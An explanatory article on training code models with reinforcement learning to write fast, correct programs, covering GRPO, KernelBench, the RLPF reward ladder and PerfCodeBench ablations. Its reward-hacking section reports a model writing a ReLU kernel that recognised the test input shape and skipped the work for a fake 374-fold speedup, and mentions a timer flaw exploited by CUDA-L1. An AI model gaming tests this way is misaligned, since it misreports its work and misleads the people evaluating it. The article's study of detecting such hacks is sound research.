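# Training code models with reinforcement learning to write fast, correct programs: staged rewards and reward hacking

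## How measured speed becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it produces and making high-scoring output more likely. For a language model that writes code, the score can come from running the program and giving less or no reward if it fails its tests. Since 2025, several research groups have extended this method to reward speed as well as correctness. Much of their work has focused on kernels, small programs that each run one operation, or several fused together, on a graphics processor (GPU). AI developers run the same kernels repeatedly, so even a modest speedup saves money and energy.

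Two programs might pass the same tests, one in 100 milliseconds and the other in 20. A reward for passing tests gives both the same score, so training on it does not make the faster one more likely. Rewarding speed requires measuring it, usually as speedup, which is the running time of a baseline program divided by that of the generated program. With the slower program as the baseline, the faster one has a speedup of 5.

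Early reinforcement learning systems rewarded programs only for correctness. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave a program −1.0 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed any test and +1.0 if it passed them all. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) scored programs that the model wrote during training, whereas CodeRL used samples gathered beforehand. RLTF also applied some penalties to the specific line that caused an error, and one term of its reward rose with the share of tests passed. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) collected about 78,000 training pairs of slower and faster C++ programs, each pair written by the same human competitor, and trained models to turn the slower program into the faster one. Its best model achieved an average speedup of 6.86 with eight attempts per program, compared with 3.66 for the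 average human. But the models learned by imitating recorded edits, and no reward depended on how fast their own programs ran. Correctness remained the usual goal in reinforcement learning. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) groups CodeRL with two later systems that share this goal, B-Coder and RLEF.

### One training step

*RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up. Each task has a problem description, a working but unoptimised baseline program, an expert reference (a faster program written by a human expert, which sets the target speed) and a harness, the code that runs and checks the model's programs. The model reads the description and writes eight programs, or rollouts. For each rollout, the harness extracts the code, compiles it if necessary, runs it and checks its output. If the output is right, the harness compares the running time with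 those of the baseline and the expert reference. A formula converts the outcome into one number, the reward. The training algorithm uses these rewards to adjust the model's weights before the next task.

The algorithm here is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict what reward to expect. GRPO does without it and compares each rollout with the others for the same task. If a group has G rollouts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

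A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. In the basic version every token of a program gets the same advantage, so the update does not separate the clever line from the boilerplate around it. The algorithm also limits how far one update can move the probabilities and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

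Suppose four rollouts all pass their tests and each gets a reward of 1. Every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of each advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, and all four advantages are zero. The rewards therefore contribute nothing to the model's update, even if one program ran five times faster than the rest. The same happens when all four fail and get a reward of 0. The training procedure in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) keeps only samples with a nonzero advantage and updates the model once it has enough of them.

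If the reward is the speedup over the baseline, three programs that match the baseline's speed and one that runs five times as fast earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 5. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.73. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each slow program −0.58 and the fast one +1.73, so the update makes the model more likely to write programs like the fast one.

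Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify timing noise. If the 5 were 1.04, the advantages would stay the same (apart from the effect of the small constant), because the standard deviation shrinks along with the differences. A 4% gap, which may be only timer noise, then moves the model as much as a fivefold speedup. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a related bias with pass-or-fail rewards, where advantages grow when nearly all the rollouts in a group pass or nearly all fail. One success among eight gets an advantage of about 2.6, while each of four successes among eight gets 1. Larger advantages seem useful for rare successes on hard programming tasks, but not for timing noise.

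### KernelBench

Many of these experiments use the same benchmark, whose tasks assume some familiarity with GPU software. PyTorch is a widely used Python library for building and running neural networks. In its ordinary "eager" mode, it runs operations one at a time, launching a separate ready-made kernel for each. Its compiler, torch.compile, first analyzes the sequence of operations and fuses some of them into fewer kernels. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for low-level programming of its GPUs, in which the programmer manages threads and memory directly. Triton is a higher-level language, embedded in Python, that handles much of that detail automatically.

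*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks, each giving the model a PyTorch program to replace with a faster one that produces the same output. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a good programmer would try to fuse, and Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks, such as AlexNet. The model can replace any of the operations with its own kernels and leave the rest to PyTorch.

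To test correctness, the harness feeds both programs five sets of random inputs and compares the outputs. The values vary from set to set, but the input dimensions stay fixed. No finite set of tests can prove two programs equivalent, and the general problem is undecidable, but five sets looked like enough in a trial with 100 generated kernels. The 50 kernels that passed all five sets also passed all 100 when the test used 100 random sets, and the 19 that returned wrong values failed every time. This is good evidence that five sets catch ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't show whether they would catch a program that works only on the kind of inputs the tests draw.

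For timing, the harness uses a GPU with no other work on it, makes three warm-up runs and takes the mean of 100 timed ones. Ouyang and colleagues then summarise a model's results with

fast_p = (tasks with a correct program whose speedup exceeds p) / (all tasks)

Suppose a model attempts five tasks, fails two and reaches speedups of 0.8, 1.3 and 5 on the others. Its fast_0 is 60%, which is its rate of correct answers. Its fast_1 is 40% and its fast_2 is 20%. The measure counts only whether a speedup exceeds the threshold, so under fast_1 a program 1% faster than PyTorch counts as much as one fifty times faster.

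In February 2025, the best models beat eager PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks on average. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did so on 53% by July 2026. That study took the best of five attempts, while the older figure is based on one, but it also used a faster baseline and stricter tests.

### Why speed is a hard reward

A program's running time is meaningful only if the program is correct, because one that skips the work can finish very quickly. Of the 100 kernels in that KernelBench trial, 17 failed to compile, 10 crashed, 4 returned output of the wrong shape and 19 returned wrong values. Designers therefore use a correctness gate, which rewards speed only if the program passes its tests. The simplest such reward is C × speedup, where C is 1 if the program passes and 0 otherwise.

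The gate brings back the problem of equal rewards. On a hard task, or early in training, all eight rollouts may fail and score zero, which leaves GRPO with no learning signal when one would be most useful. A common solution is a staged reward, which gives different feedback at successive steps, such as compiling, running, being correct and being fast, so that programs that fail at different steps get different rewards. CodeRL's four reward levels already did this for correctness, and Jing and colleagues extend the idea to a range from failed code to expert speed. The drawback is that a staged reward gives credit to programs that are of no use in themselves, so the designer has to choose the steps so that a failed program never scores higher than a working one.

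Rewards for speed are hard to put on a common scale. A faster program may save seconds on one task and only a millisecond on another. Dividing by the baseline's time removes that difference, but tasks also differ in how much they can be sped up. Among the better kernels that Ouyang and colleagues found, one multiplied a matrix by a diagonal matrix 13 times faster than PyTorch because it skipped the zeros. Another sped up Softsign, a simple function, by a factor of 1.3. The larger speedup reflects the task at least as much as the programming. Large rewards also distort the comparison within a group. With rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 50, the advantages are −0.61, −0.56, −0.56 and +1.73, so training discourages the two correct programs with a reward of 1 almost as strongly as the broken one.

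Timing measurements are also noisy. Shypula and colleagues timed 500 pairs of identical programs with a tool made for precise benchmarking. Every speedup should have been 1, but the mean was 1.12, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91 by chance. They moved their measurements to gem5, a processor simulator that returns the same time whenever it runs the same deterministic program. GPU harnesses mostly use real hardware and try to reduce the noise. Repeated KernelBench timings of one program vary by less than 3% of their mean. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, replaced the benchmark's default timer with a more reliable one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, allow only one task on a GPU at a time. Designers can be tempted to measure less carefully during training because the harness must time so many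 programs. Jing and colleagues take the median of three runs when they evaluate a model but time each program only once during training. Random noise doesn't consistently favour any kind of program, but a model can learn to exploit a flaw in the timer, like the one that came to light with the 2025 system CUDA-L1.

Very short tasks also distort measured speed. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark, reports that dozens of Level 1 and Level 2 tasks finished within microseconds on an H100 GPU. On tasks this short, the fixed time needed to launch a kernel can hide the difference between a good kernel and a naive one, so the revision made the inputs larger.

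However accurate the timing, a measured speedup also depends on the baseline. Nvidia's recent GPUs have special units for matrix multiplication, and one line of PyTorch code lets ordinary 32-bit programs use them in a slightly less precise mode called TF32. The standard KernelBench baseline leaves this mode off. When Zhang and colleagues turned it on, GPT-5.5's average speedup on Level 2 fell from 1.67 to 0.88 with the same kernels and tests, so its kernels were on average slower than the baseline. Across all levels, with stricter tests as well, its average fell from 1.43 to 0.88, and none of the seven models tested averaged above 1.

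The models can still write fast kernels. In a 16-bit number format, for which PyTorch uses the special units by default, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 on Level 2, so the 32-bit result reflects the old baseline more than the model's limits. A more sophisticated baseline is not always harder to beat. In the original KernelBench results, DeepSeek-R1 beat eager PyTorch on 12% of Level 1 tasks and torch.compile on 38%, because the compiled programs carry an overhead that matters when the kernel is small.

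Measured speed also depends on the machine, so a reward based on timings from one machine favors programs that are fast on that machine. DeepSeek-R1's kernels beat PyTorch on 36% of Level 2 tasks on an Nvidia L40S GPU and on 47% on an Nvidia A10G.

### Reward hacking, over-optimisation and lazy optimisation

Measured speedup is a proxy for the designer's goal of useful programs that run in less time. A model can raise measured speedup without writing such programs, and the ways it can do this need different remedies.

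Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the work that the reward stands for. One KernelBench task asks for a faster ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The standard test inputs lay between 0 and 1, so the right answer was always the input itself. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues measured a "speedup" of 374. The kernel passed the correctness gate because no test input was negative. To catch such hacks, they also ran each kernel on three altered versions of the inputs: three times as large, a hundred times smaller, and with the sign flipped. The flipped signs expose the fake ReLU. Two language models then read the code of the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch, and a manual check of the kernels that both had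 flagged confirmed four more hacks that the tests had missed.

Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy so far that the real goal stops improving or gets worse, and it can happen without any cheating. For example, a kernel can do all its work and run twice as fast but need three times the memory, so it may crash in a production system with no memory to spare. A reward for speed would still rank it above a slower kernel that fits. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% had higher peak memory use than the PyTorch versions. That figure comes from prompting a finished model, so it shows that speed and memory use do not always improve together, but not that training for speed was the cause. Stricter output tests would not help, since the output is correct. The designer has to measure memory too, or knowingly accept higher memory use in exchange for speed.

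Lazy optimisation means speeding up a trivial part of a task and leaving the costly part untouched. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the model wrote a kernel for a simple summation and left every other operation to PyTorch, although the larger gains lay in fusing them. If such a summation took 5% of the running time, even a kernel that took no time would give a speedup of only 1.05 times. The program is correct and the gain is real, so stricter tests or more accurate timing would not catch it, and it counts as a success under fast_1.

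## RLPF: a reward ladder from failed code to expert speed

RLPF (reinforcement learning from performance feedback), a method from July 2026, scores every rollout on one scale, from an answer with no code to a program as fast as an expert's. Training with RLPF raised the share of test tasks solved by Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, from 11.1% to 54.6%. But a plain reward for passing the tests raised it to 50.0%, so the case for RLPF depends mainly on how fast its correct programs are. *Performance-Aligned LLMs for Generating Fast HPC Code* (Nichols, Polasam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same abbreviation for a different method, in which a second model learns from pairs of fast and slow programs to predict the reward.

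### The reward

A failed program earns −0.05 if the harness finds no code in the model's answer, 0 if the code does not compile, 0.05 if the program crashes and 0.10 if it runs but returns the wrong output. A correct program earns

R = max(0.15, CGRE + 0.16 × F + 0.10 × E)

where F is 1 if the program beats the baseline and E is 1 if it at least matches the expert reference. Otherwise they are 0. CGRE stands for correctness-gated relative efficiency, and it measures how much of the gap between the baseline and the expert a program closes:

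CGRE = C × clamp((T_base − T) / (T_base − T_ref), 0, 1)

Here C is the correctness gate (1 or 0), T is the program's running time, and T_base and T_ref are the running times of the baseline and the expert reference. The clamp sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

Take a task with a baseline of 100 ms and an expert reference of 20 ms, so that the gap is 80 ms.

| Outcome | Running time | CGRE | Reward |
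|---|---|---|---|
| No code in the answer | – | 0 | −0.05 |
| Does not compile | – | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes | – | 0 | 0.05 |
| Wrong output | – | 0 | 0.10 |
| Correct | 150 ms | 0 | 0.15 |
| Correct | 99 ms | 0.013 | 0.173 |
| Correct | 60 ms | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| Correct | 21 ms | 0.988 | 1.148 |
| Correct | 20 ms | 1 | 1.26 |
| Correct | 5 ms | 1 | 1.26 |

No failed program can outscore a correct one, and no task can give a reward above 1.26, whether the expert's speedup is 1.3 or 130. This cap addresses the problem that some tasks leave far more room for speedup than others. It also limits the reward for a faked timing, although a convincing fake still gets the full 1.26.

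The trained model's card, as displayed by the hosting company FriendliAI, lists the same bonuses and failure values but omits the 0.15 floor. Anyone rebuilding the reward from the card alone would have to guess what a correct but slow program earns.

CGRE measures time saved rather than speedup. In the example, going from 100 ms to 50 ms closes 62.5% of the gap, while doubling the speed again, to 25 ms, closes only another 31%. This imbalance grows as the expert reference gets faster relative to the baseline. If it is 100 times faster, a program with a speedup of 10 has already closed 91% of the gap, so the remaining factor of ten earns 0.09 plus the expert bonus of 0.10.

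Two results from the RLPF paper show how loosely CGRE follows speedup. On a Python task that reads fields out of JSON records, the trained model's program was only 1.27 times as fast as the baseline, yet its CGRE was 1.00 because the expert's program was hardly any faster. On a task that adds up numbers on many processor cores at once, the speedup was 101 and the CGRE 0.99. Those two figures imply that the expert's program is at least twice as fast as the model's. When the baseline is very slow, a program can therefore have a CGRE close to 1 and still take twice as long as the expert's.

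### What GRPO does with these numbers

Under GRPO, the effect of these rewards depends on how the other programs in the group score. Suppose that in a group of eight, six programs fail to compile, one crashes and one returns the wrong output. A pass-or-fail reward would give all eight a zero. RLPF gives 0 to each program that doesn't compile, 0.05 to the one that crashes and 0.10 to the one with the wrong output, so their advantages are −0.54, +0.90 and +2.33.

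GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the scale of the rewards. In this group, a reward of 0.10 therefore reinforces the broken program almost as strongly as a pass-or-fail reward would reinforce a lone success among eight rollouts. This is useful early in training, when a program that runs is an improvement on one that does not compile. However, the model could settle for programs that merely run, and Kevin's developers saw rewards for partial progress backfire when training their system to write CUDA kernels.

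A fast program in the group changes which programs the update encourages. Suppose five programs fail to compile, one gives the wrong output, one is correct but slower than the baseline, and one matches the expert. Their advantages are −0.46, −0.22, −0.09 and +2.62, respectively, so the update discourages every program except the fastest, including, very slightly, the slow correct one. A pass-or-fail reward would have given both correct programs an advantage of +1.73. Compared with that reward, RLPF encourages correctness in general somewhat less and speed more, most strongly in groups that contain an excellent program.

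The 0.15 floor makes the bonus for beating the baseline necessary, even though CGRE already rises as soon as a program is faster than the baseline. Without the bonus, a correct program that falls short of the expert would earn the larger of 0.15 and its CGRE, so every correct program that closes less than 15% of the gap would earn exactly 0.15. In the 100 ms example, this would apply to every correct program slower than 88 ms. This reason for the bonus is inferred from the formula. The RLPF paper describes the bonus more simply, as a reward for the first useful step past the baseline.

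Suppose four correct programs take 120, 100, 95 and 89 ms. Without the bonus, each earns 0.15, so every advantage is zero and training does not favor the 89 ms program over the 120 ms one. With the bonus, they earn 0.15, 0.15, 0.2225 and 0.2975, which gives advantages of −0.90, −0.90, +0.29 and +1.51. A bonus of 0.16 is just large enough to raise the reward for the smallest improvement above the 0.15 floor.

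The flat stretch covers only speedups below about 1.18, because closing 15% of the gap always saves less than 15% of the baseline's running time. It matters for a model that is just starting to find small improvements, but hardly at all for one that is already doubling the speed.

The flat stretch would also have absorbed timing noise. Suppose eight correct programs all run exactly as fast as the baseline, but by chance the timer shows 99 ms for four of them and 101 ms for the others. With the bonus, the four timed at 99 ms earn 0.1725 and the others earn 0.15, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1 and −1. Without the bonus, all eight would earn 0.15 and would not affect the update. RLPF times each training program only once, so it doesn't average out this noise before updating the model.

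### PerfCodeBench

Both CGRE and the tasks come from *PerfCodeBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark paper published two months before RLPF. *PerfCodeBench* contains 1,854 tasks drawn from public code libraries, benchmark suites and research software. They include parsing, compression, database queries and numerical work in C, C++, Go, Java, Python and CUDA. C++ accounts for 59% of the tasks and CUDA for 7%, so most of the evidence on RLPF concerns CPU code rather than GPU kernels.

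Each task has an automatic test that compares the program's result with the correct answer. Most tests require an exact match, but some numerical tasks allow a small tolerance. The model receives the baseline's full source code and must return a complete replacement file with the same interface.

One published example is a join between two lists sorted by time, where each record in one list needs the latest earlier entry in the other. The baseline runs a new binary search for each record and takes 976 ms. Since both lists are sorted, the reference solution can step through them together in a single pass, which takes 89 ms. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a version that uses the same idea with less overhead and takes 62 ms. The benchmark should reward this sort of improvement because it depends on a property of the data that the baseline doesn't use.

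The benchmark's creators turned a limited number of such ideas into 1,854 tasks by expanding templates into variants that differ in properties such as input size, data density and number of repetitions. They started with over 8,000 instances, dropped those whose reference was no faster than the baseline, capped the number of variants per family and removed or downgraded tasks with unstable timings. The benchmark takes little compute to run and is fairly clean, but many of its tasks are near-copies of one another, which affects almost every comparison in the RLPF experiment.

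The word "expert" also needs some care, because Jing and colleagues list as a limitation that they constructed some of the benchmark's baselines and references themselves rather than taking the code directly from one source. One published example, which asks for the k highest scores in a long Python list, shows why this matters. The baseline sorts the whole list and takes 11.8 seconds, while the reference keeps only the best k seen so far and takes 1.07 seconds. GPT-5.4's program takes 0.029 seconds, which is 37 times faster than the reference, yet the printed fragment of its code uses the same method. The explanation may be elsewhere in the file, but the benchmark paper does not give one. The CGRE score does not reveal this gap, because a program 37 times faster than the reference gets 1.00, the same as one that ties it.

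In the other example, a matrix transpose in CUDA, the reference ran out of time. GPT-5.4 solved only 3 of the benchmark's 125 CUDA tasks, compared with an average of 82% across the five other languages. GPU programming is hard for language models, but the reference's timeout suggests that the time limits or the set-up may also have contributed to the low CUDA score.

The CGRE averages in the two papers are not comparable. In the benchmark paper, Qwen3.6-27B solved 4.3% of the tasks but has an average CGRE of 65.1%, so that average must leave out the failures. The RLPF paper counts every failure as zero, so its averages are lower and better reflect what a user would get.

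### The training run

The RLPF team divided the benchmark into 1,413 training tasks, 135 validation tasks and 306 test tasks, keeping each family of variants within one set. They trained the model using GRPO, with eight rollouts per task and a limit of 768 tokens per answer. They used LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. The run took about 75 hours on eight Nvidia A800 GPUs. The smoothed training reward peaked around step 1,552 and then slipped, so the team chose a checkpoint near the peak, which the model card at FriendliAI lists as step 1,500.

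For comparison, they trained the same model on the same data with other rewards. One run rewarded only correctness, and another rewarded only running time. Three runs each removed one part of the RLPF reward, and one replaced the expert references with programs written by GPT-5.4. All figures below are percentages of the 306 test tasks, except CGRE, which is an average over all 306.

| Training | Correct | Beats baseline | Matches expert | CGRE |
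|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-32B) | 11.1 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Full RLPF | 54.6 | 46.4 | 25.8 | 38.6 |
| Correctness only | 50.0 | 31.7 | 16.3 | 29.0 |
| Running time only | 37.9 | 31.7 | 17.7 | 24.7 |
| RLPF without baseline bonus | 40.5 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 25.4 |
| RLPF without expert bonus | 39.9 | 31.1 | 19.6 | 25.1 |
| RLPF without steps for failures | 39.5 | 31.1 | 19.0 | 24.2 |
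| RLPF with GPT-5.4 references | 50.3 | 42.8 | 25.5 | 36.5 |

The RLPF team attributes most of the increase in correct programs to code that fits the expected format and compiles, which has little to do with speed. The original model often failed before the harness could measure anything, and one recurring mistake was to return a single function where the harness needed a whole file. Training on correctness alone also teaches the model to avoid these failures, and it increased the number of correct programs nearly as much.

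RLPF had a clearer effect on the speed of the correct programs. After correctness-only training, 97 of the 153 correct programs (63%) beat the baseline. After RLPF, 142 of 167 did (85%). Training on running time alone gave almost the same share, 84%, but only 116 correct programs. Rewarding speed therefore seems to make the model write faster code, and RLPF did this without reducing correctness.

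A task-by-task comparison supports this reading. RLPF solved 34 tasks that the correctness-only model missed and missed 20 that the correctness-only model solved, so the two were fairly even on correctness. The gap was wider on speed. RLPF beat the baseline on 58 tasks where the correctness-only model did not, and the reverse was true on 13 tasks, a figure obtained by subtraction.

Of the 142 programs that beat the baseline, 63 were still slower than the expert reference. GPT-5.4, without this training, solved 78.1% of the test tasks with an average CGRE of 56.2%. Gemma-4-26B, a smaller open model from Google, solved 59.8% with an average CGRE of 39.7%, about level with the trained Qwen. That is a modest result for Qwen, because it had trained on 1,413 tasks in the same format and Gemma, a model of similar size, had not.

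### Which parts of the reward matter

Removing any one part of the reward lowered the share of correct programs by 14 or 15 percentage points. These drops are suspiciously similar, and at least one is hard to explain, so they may not show that each part is essential. The expert bonus goes only to programs that already match the expert, so it is unclear why removing it would lead to 45 fewer correct solutions. Similarly, the baseline bonus's effect on the flat stretch below a speedup of 1.18 could explain why a smaller share of the correct programs were fast (79% instead of 85%), but not why so many fewer programs were correct.

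Stranger still, the correctness-only run solved half of the tasks, ten percentage points more than any of the three partial versions, even though it had neither bonus and no reward steps for failures.

Each version ran only once, with the same random seed, and the RLPF paper acknowledges that these results cannot establish that every component is necessary. Single runs are especially unreliable on this test set because several of its task families have 16 variants each, and a model that learns the trick for one variant tends to solve them all. Missing three such families would lower the score by 48 tasks, or 15.7 points, about as much as each ablation did. This could explain the drops without assuming anything about the bonuses, but it has not been established.

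There is some evidence that the differences between runs are real. The two runs with the complete formula, one with expert references and one with GPT-5.4's, reached 54.6% and 50.3%, while all three partial versions landed near 40%. Chance could produce that pattern, but it isn't the one we would most expect from chance. There is also a plausible reason why removing the reward steps for failed programs would hurt. If this also removed the 0.15 floor, a correct but slow program would have earned no more than a broken one. The reward would then have resembled the one based on running time alone, which had a similar result, 37.9%. Repeating each run with a few different seeds would show whether the differences are real, but each run would take roughly 550 to 600 GPU-hours.

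The RLPF paper's failure counts raise a more basic doubt about whether the ladder's separate rewards for different kinds of failure helped. According to one breakdown, 266 of the original model's 272 failed test programs did not compile, and 6 failed at a later stage. The separate rewards help only if programs fail in different ways. When all eight programs in a group fail to compile, each earns 0, as it would under a pass-or-fail reward. If the training tasks resembled the test tasks, the rewards for crashes and wrong outputs would seldom have applied early in training, which would fit with how well correctness-only training did without them.

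That argument depends on a number that the paper contradicts. Another table gives the original model 225 failures in compiling and running combined, fewer than the 266 in compiling alone. For the trained model, the combined figure is 90 and the figure for compiling alone is 131. The difference is 41 in both cases, so the two tables may classify the same 41 tasks differently. On either count, most of the original model's failures came before the program produced any output to check, but it is uncertain how many kinds of failure the ladder had to separate.

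### References written by a model

RLPF needs a fast reference for each task, and someone has to write it. To reduce this work, the team tried running GPT-5.4 on the training tasks. Wherever its program was correct, they used that program's running time as the target instead of the expert's. They still tested the trained model against the expert references.

The result was close to the original, with 50.3% correct instead of 54.6% and a CGRE of 36.5% instead of 38.6%. The number of programs that matched the expert hardly changed, at 78 and 79. This makes some sense, because GPT-5.4 matches or beats the expert reference on about half of the test tasks, so its programs are often no easier to match. However, GPT-5.4 is a less consistent source of targets. It provides none for tasks it fails, and when its program is mediocre, the trained model can earn the full 1.26 reward just by tying with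 it.

This is probably the most practical result in the paper for anyone who wants to apply the method to code without expert solutions. Like the others, it comes from a single run, and it does not show that the approach works on tasks too hard for the stronger model, where it would be most useful.

### Transfer to EffiBench-X

To test whether what the model had learned applied beyond one harness, the RLPF team ran it on part of EffiBench-X, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, in five languages. Correctness barely changed. On the problems that both the original and the trained model solved, the trained model's programs were 3.9% faster by geometric mean and ran faster in 57.9% of the comparisons.

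This effect is small next to the gains on PerfCodeBench, where the median speedup among programs that beat the baseline was 4.77. The other reward variants ranged from 2.9% slower than the original model to 1.1% faster. Each was run only once, so that range roughly indicates how much such figures can vary for reasons unrelated to a better reward, and the RLPF paper does not claim statistical significance. The flat correctness also supports the view that much of what the model learned on PerfCodeBench was how to submit a valid file for that harness.

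### How much the test set can show

The RLPF paper lists results for ten task families that it calls representative. The trained model solved 141 of the 143 test tasks in these families but only 26 of the other 163 (16%), for an overall success rate of 54.6%. The ten families also supply about 85% of the total CGRE.

A single idea often determines the results for a whole family of problems. In one Java family, the task is to count the bits two sets have in common. The trained model solved all 16 variants and reached expert speed on essentially all of them, apparently by switching to a better low-level operation. The benchmark counts that one idea 16 times. RLPF's 9.6-point advantage in CGRE over correctness-only training is equivalent to fully closing about 29 gaps, or roughly two families of this size. The evidence that RLPF produces faster code is still the strongest in the paper, but it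 comes from far fewer than 306 independent cases.

The training and test sets share no task families, so the model isn't tested on near-identical copies of its training tasks, but it can still be tested on closely related ones. All 32 Java tasks in the test set come from the bit-counting family and a family on writing records. PerfCodeBench's Java tasks on reading JSON fields must therefore be in the training or validation set. The Python family for the same kind of work is in the test set, and the trained model solved all 16 of its tasks.

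The test tasks also seem to have been easier for the model than the training tasks. Its test results would earn an average RLPF reward of about 0.50, while the smoothed average at the end of training was 0.22. Part of the difference may be because training samples answers more randomly and from a slightly later version of the model. Still, one would normally expect a model to do at least as well on the tasks it trained on.

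Of the 142 programs that beat the baseline, 27 were less than 5% faster. Many of these come from one family of tasks, which asks the program to find the interval that contains each of a series of numbers. The trained model solved all 19 variants and beat the baseline on 18, but the average CGRE was 0.01, which implies that at least 13 of the 18 were less than 5% faster. Without the 27 narrow wins, the share of tasks on which RLPF beat the baseline would fall from 46.4% to 37.6%, though the correctness-only model would presumably lose some of its 97 wins as well. CGRE is the safer measure for this family because such small speedups add almost nothing to it.

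A harness may not be able to detect a difference of a few percent. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined four Python benchmarks that pair an ordinary solution to each task with a supposedly faster one. They ran both solutions 30 times, a common recommendation for comparing running times, whereas the benchmarks' own procedures used between one and six runs. Only 94 of the 1,538 "faster" solutions (6.11%) were significantly faster. In one case, the supposedly faster version only reordered some conditions.

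Noise was only part of the problem. Le and colleagues read 308 of the pairs that showed no significant difference and found no meaningful change in 99 of them. The other 209 contained changes that could plausibly help, but the test inputs were too small to show it. PerfCodeBench is less prone to this problem because its filters require a measurably faster reference, and the baselines in its published examples take between 0.15 and 12 seconds, long enough for a real improvement to show. A median speedup of 4.77 is too large to be timing noise, but the narrow wins might be noise, since the RLPF team took the median of only three runs when they evaluated a program.

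The RLPF paper reports no audit for reward hacking. Its tests check each program's output on the inputs the harness supplies, and the fake ReLU from the KernelBench study passed a test of that kind. The results show no sign of cheating, and the largest speedups have ordinary explanations. For example, the 101-fold gain came on a task whose baseline makes processor cores wait for one another to update a shared total, which is extremely slow and fairly easy to avoid. But 24 programs were at least 20 times faster than their baselines, and the paper describes only a few of them. Running those 24 on altered inputs and reading their code would take little time compared with a 75-hour training run.

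## Training for correctness first and speed second

RLPF uses the same stepped reward throughout training. A designer can instead stage the training itself, so that the model learns to write correct programs first and fast ones afterwards. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, did this at Alibaba with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Averaged over two benchmarks, the share of tasks solved rose from 77.4% to 87.6%, and a speed score from 76.2 to 83.9 out of 100. CUDA-L1 also trains in phases, with three in total.

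When the team ran each phase's training alone, the method meant for correctness produced most of the speed gain, and the method meant for speed produced most of the correctness gain.

### A reward without a reference program

Feng and colleagues count the instructions the processor executes instead of timing the program. The count varies much less from run to run than the time does, because it doesn't depend on what else the operating system is doing. But it measures speed less directly, since a program with fewer instructions can still be slower if it spends longer waiting for memory.

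The reward uses no expert reference. Feng and colleagues argue that even a carefully tuned human program may not be the fastest one possible, so they compare each correct program with the other correct programs that the model wrote for the same task. If a program executes N instructions, its performance is C = −log N, and a correct program earns

R = 1 + (C − C_min) × min(1, C_max − C_min) / (C_max − C_min)

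where C_min and C_max belong to the slowest and fastest correct programs in the group. A program that fails a test earns 0, one without the required function earns −0.5, and an answer in the wrong format earns −1.5.

If three correct programs execute 100, 50 and 25 million instructions, their rewards are 1, 1.5 and 2. If they execute 100, 98 and 95 million instead, their rewards are 1, 1.02 and 1.05, assuming the logarithm is natural. The formula compresses large differences to fit between 1 and 2 but does not stretch small ones, so a program that executes slightly fewer instructions gets only a slightly higher reward.

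If programs are compared only with one another, the only correct program in a group gets no credit for speed, however fast it is. The average reward also can't show whether the model's programs are getting faster over the course of training, because the programs they are compared with change as the model does.

### The two phases

For the first phase, the original model wrote 100 programs for each of about 3,800 problems, 790 of them from the programming-puzzle site LeetCode and the rest synthetic. The team ran the programs and arranged them in pairs. Only one program was correct in 90% of the pairs, while in the other 10% both were correct and one was faster. The team then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to favour the better program in each pair. This phase is offline, meaning the programs are fixed before training starts.

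A simpler offline method trained the model to imitate the fastest correct programs. On Mercury, a benchmark of 256 LeetCode problems, it raised the share of tasks solved from 77.2% to 83.2% but lowered the speed score from 74.8 to 66.4. Feng and colleagues suggest that on hard problems the model's few correct answers were mostly brute-force solutions, so even the fastest was a poor example.

The mix of pairs also affects correctness and speed. DPO averaged 87.2% correct with a speed score of 78.0 when it used no speed pairs, 83.7% and 79.9 when half the pairs were speed pairs, and 76.0% and 78.5 when all of them were. With only speed pairs, the model solved fewer problems than before training, and its programs were slower than with an even mix. One likely reason is that speed pairs include only correct programs, so they contain no mistakes for the model to learn to avoid.

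In the second phase, the model writes 64 new programs for each problem and is trained on them with the reward above. Because this phase is online, the model can learn from programs better than any in the original sample. The phase still trains for correctness, since every correct program earns at least 1 and every failure earns 0 or less. But speed now affects the reward of every correct program, whereas in the first phase it decided only a tenth of the pairs.

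### "Error-insensitive" training

The second phase uses RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) instead of GRPO. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other programs in the group from each program's reward. Unlike GRPO, it does not divide the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that can turn timer noise into a strong training signal.

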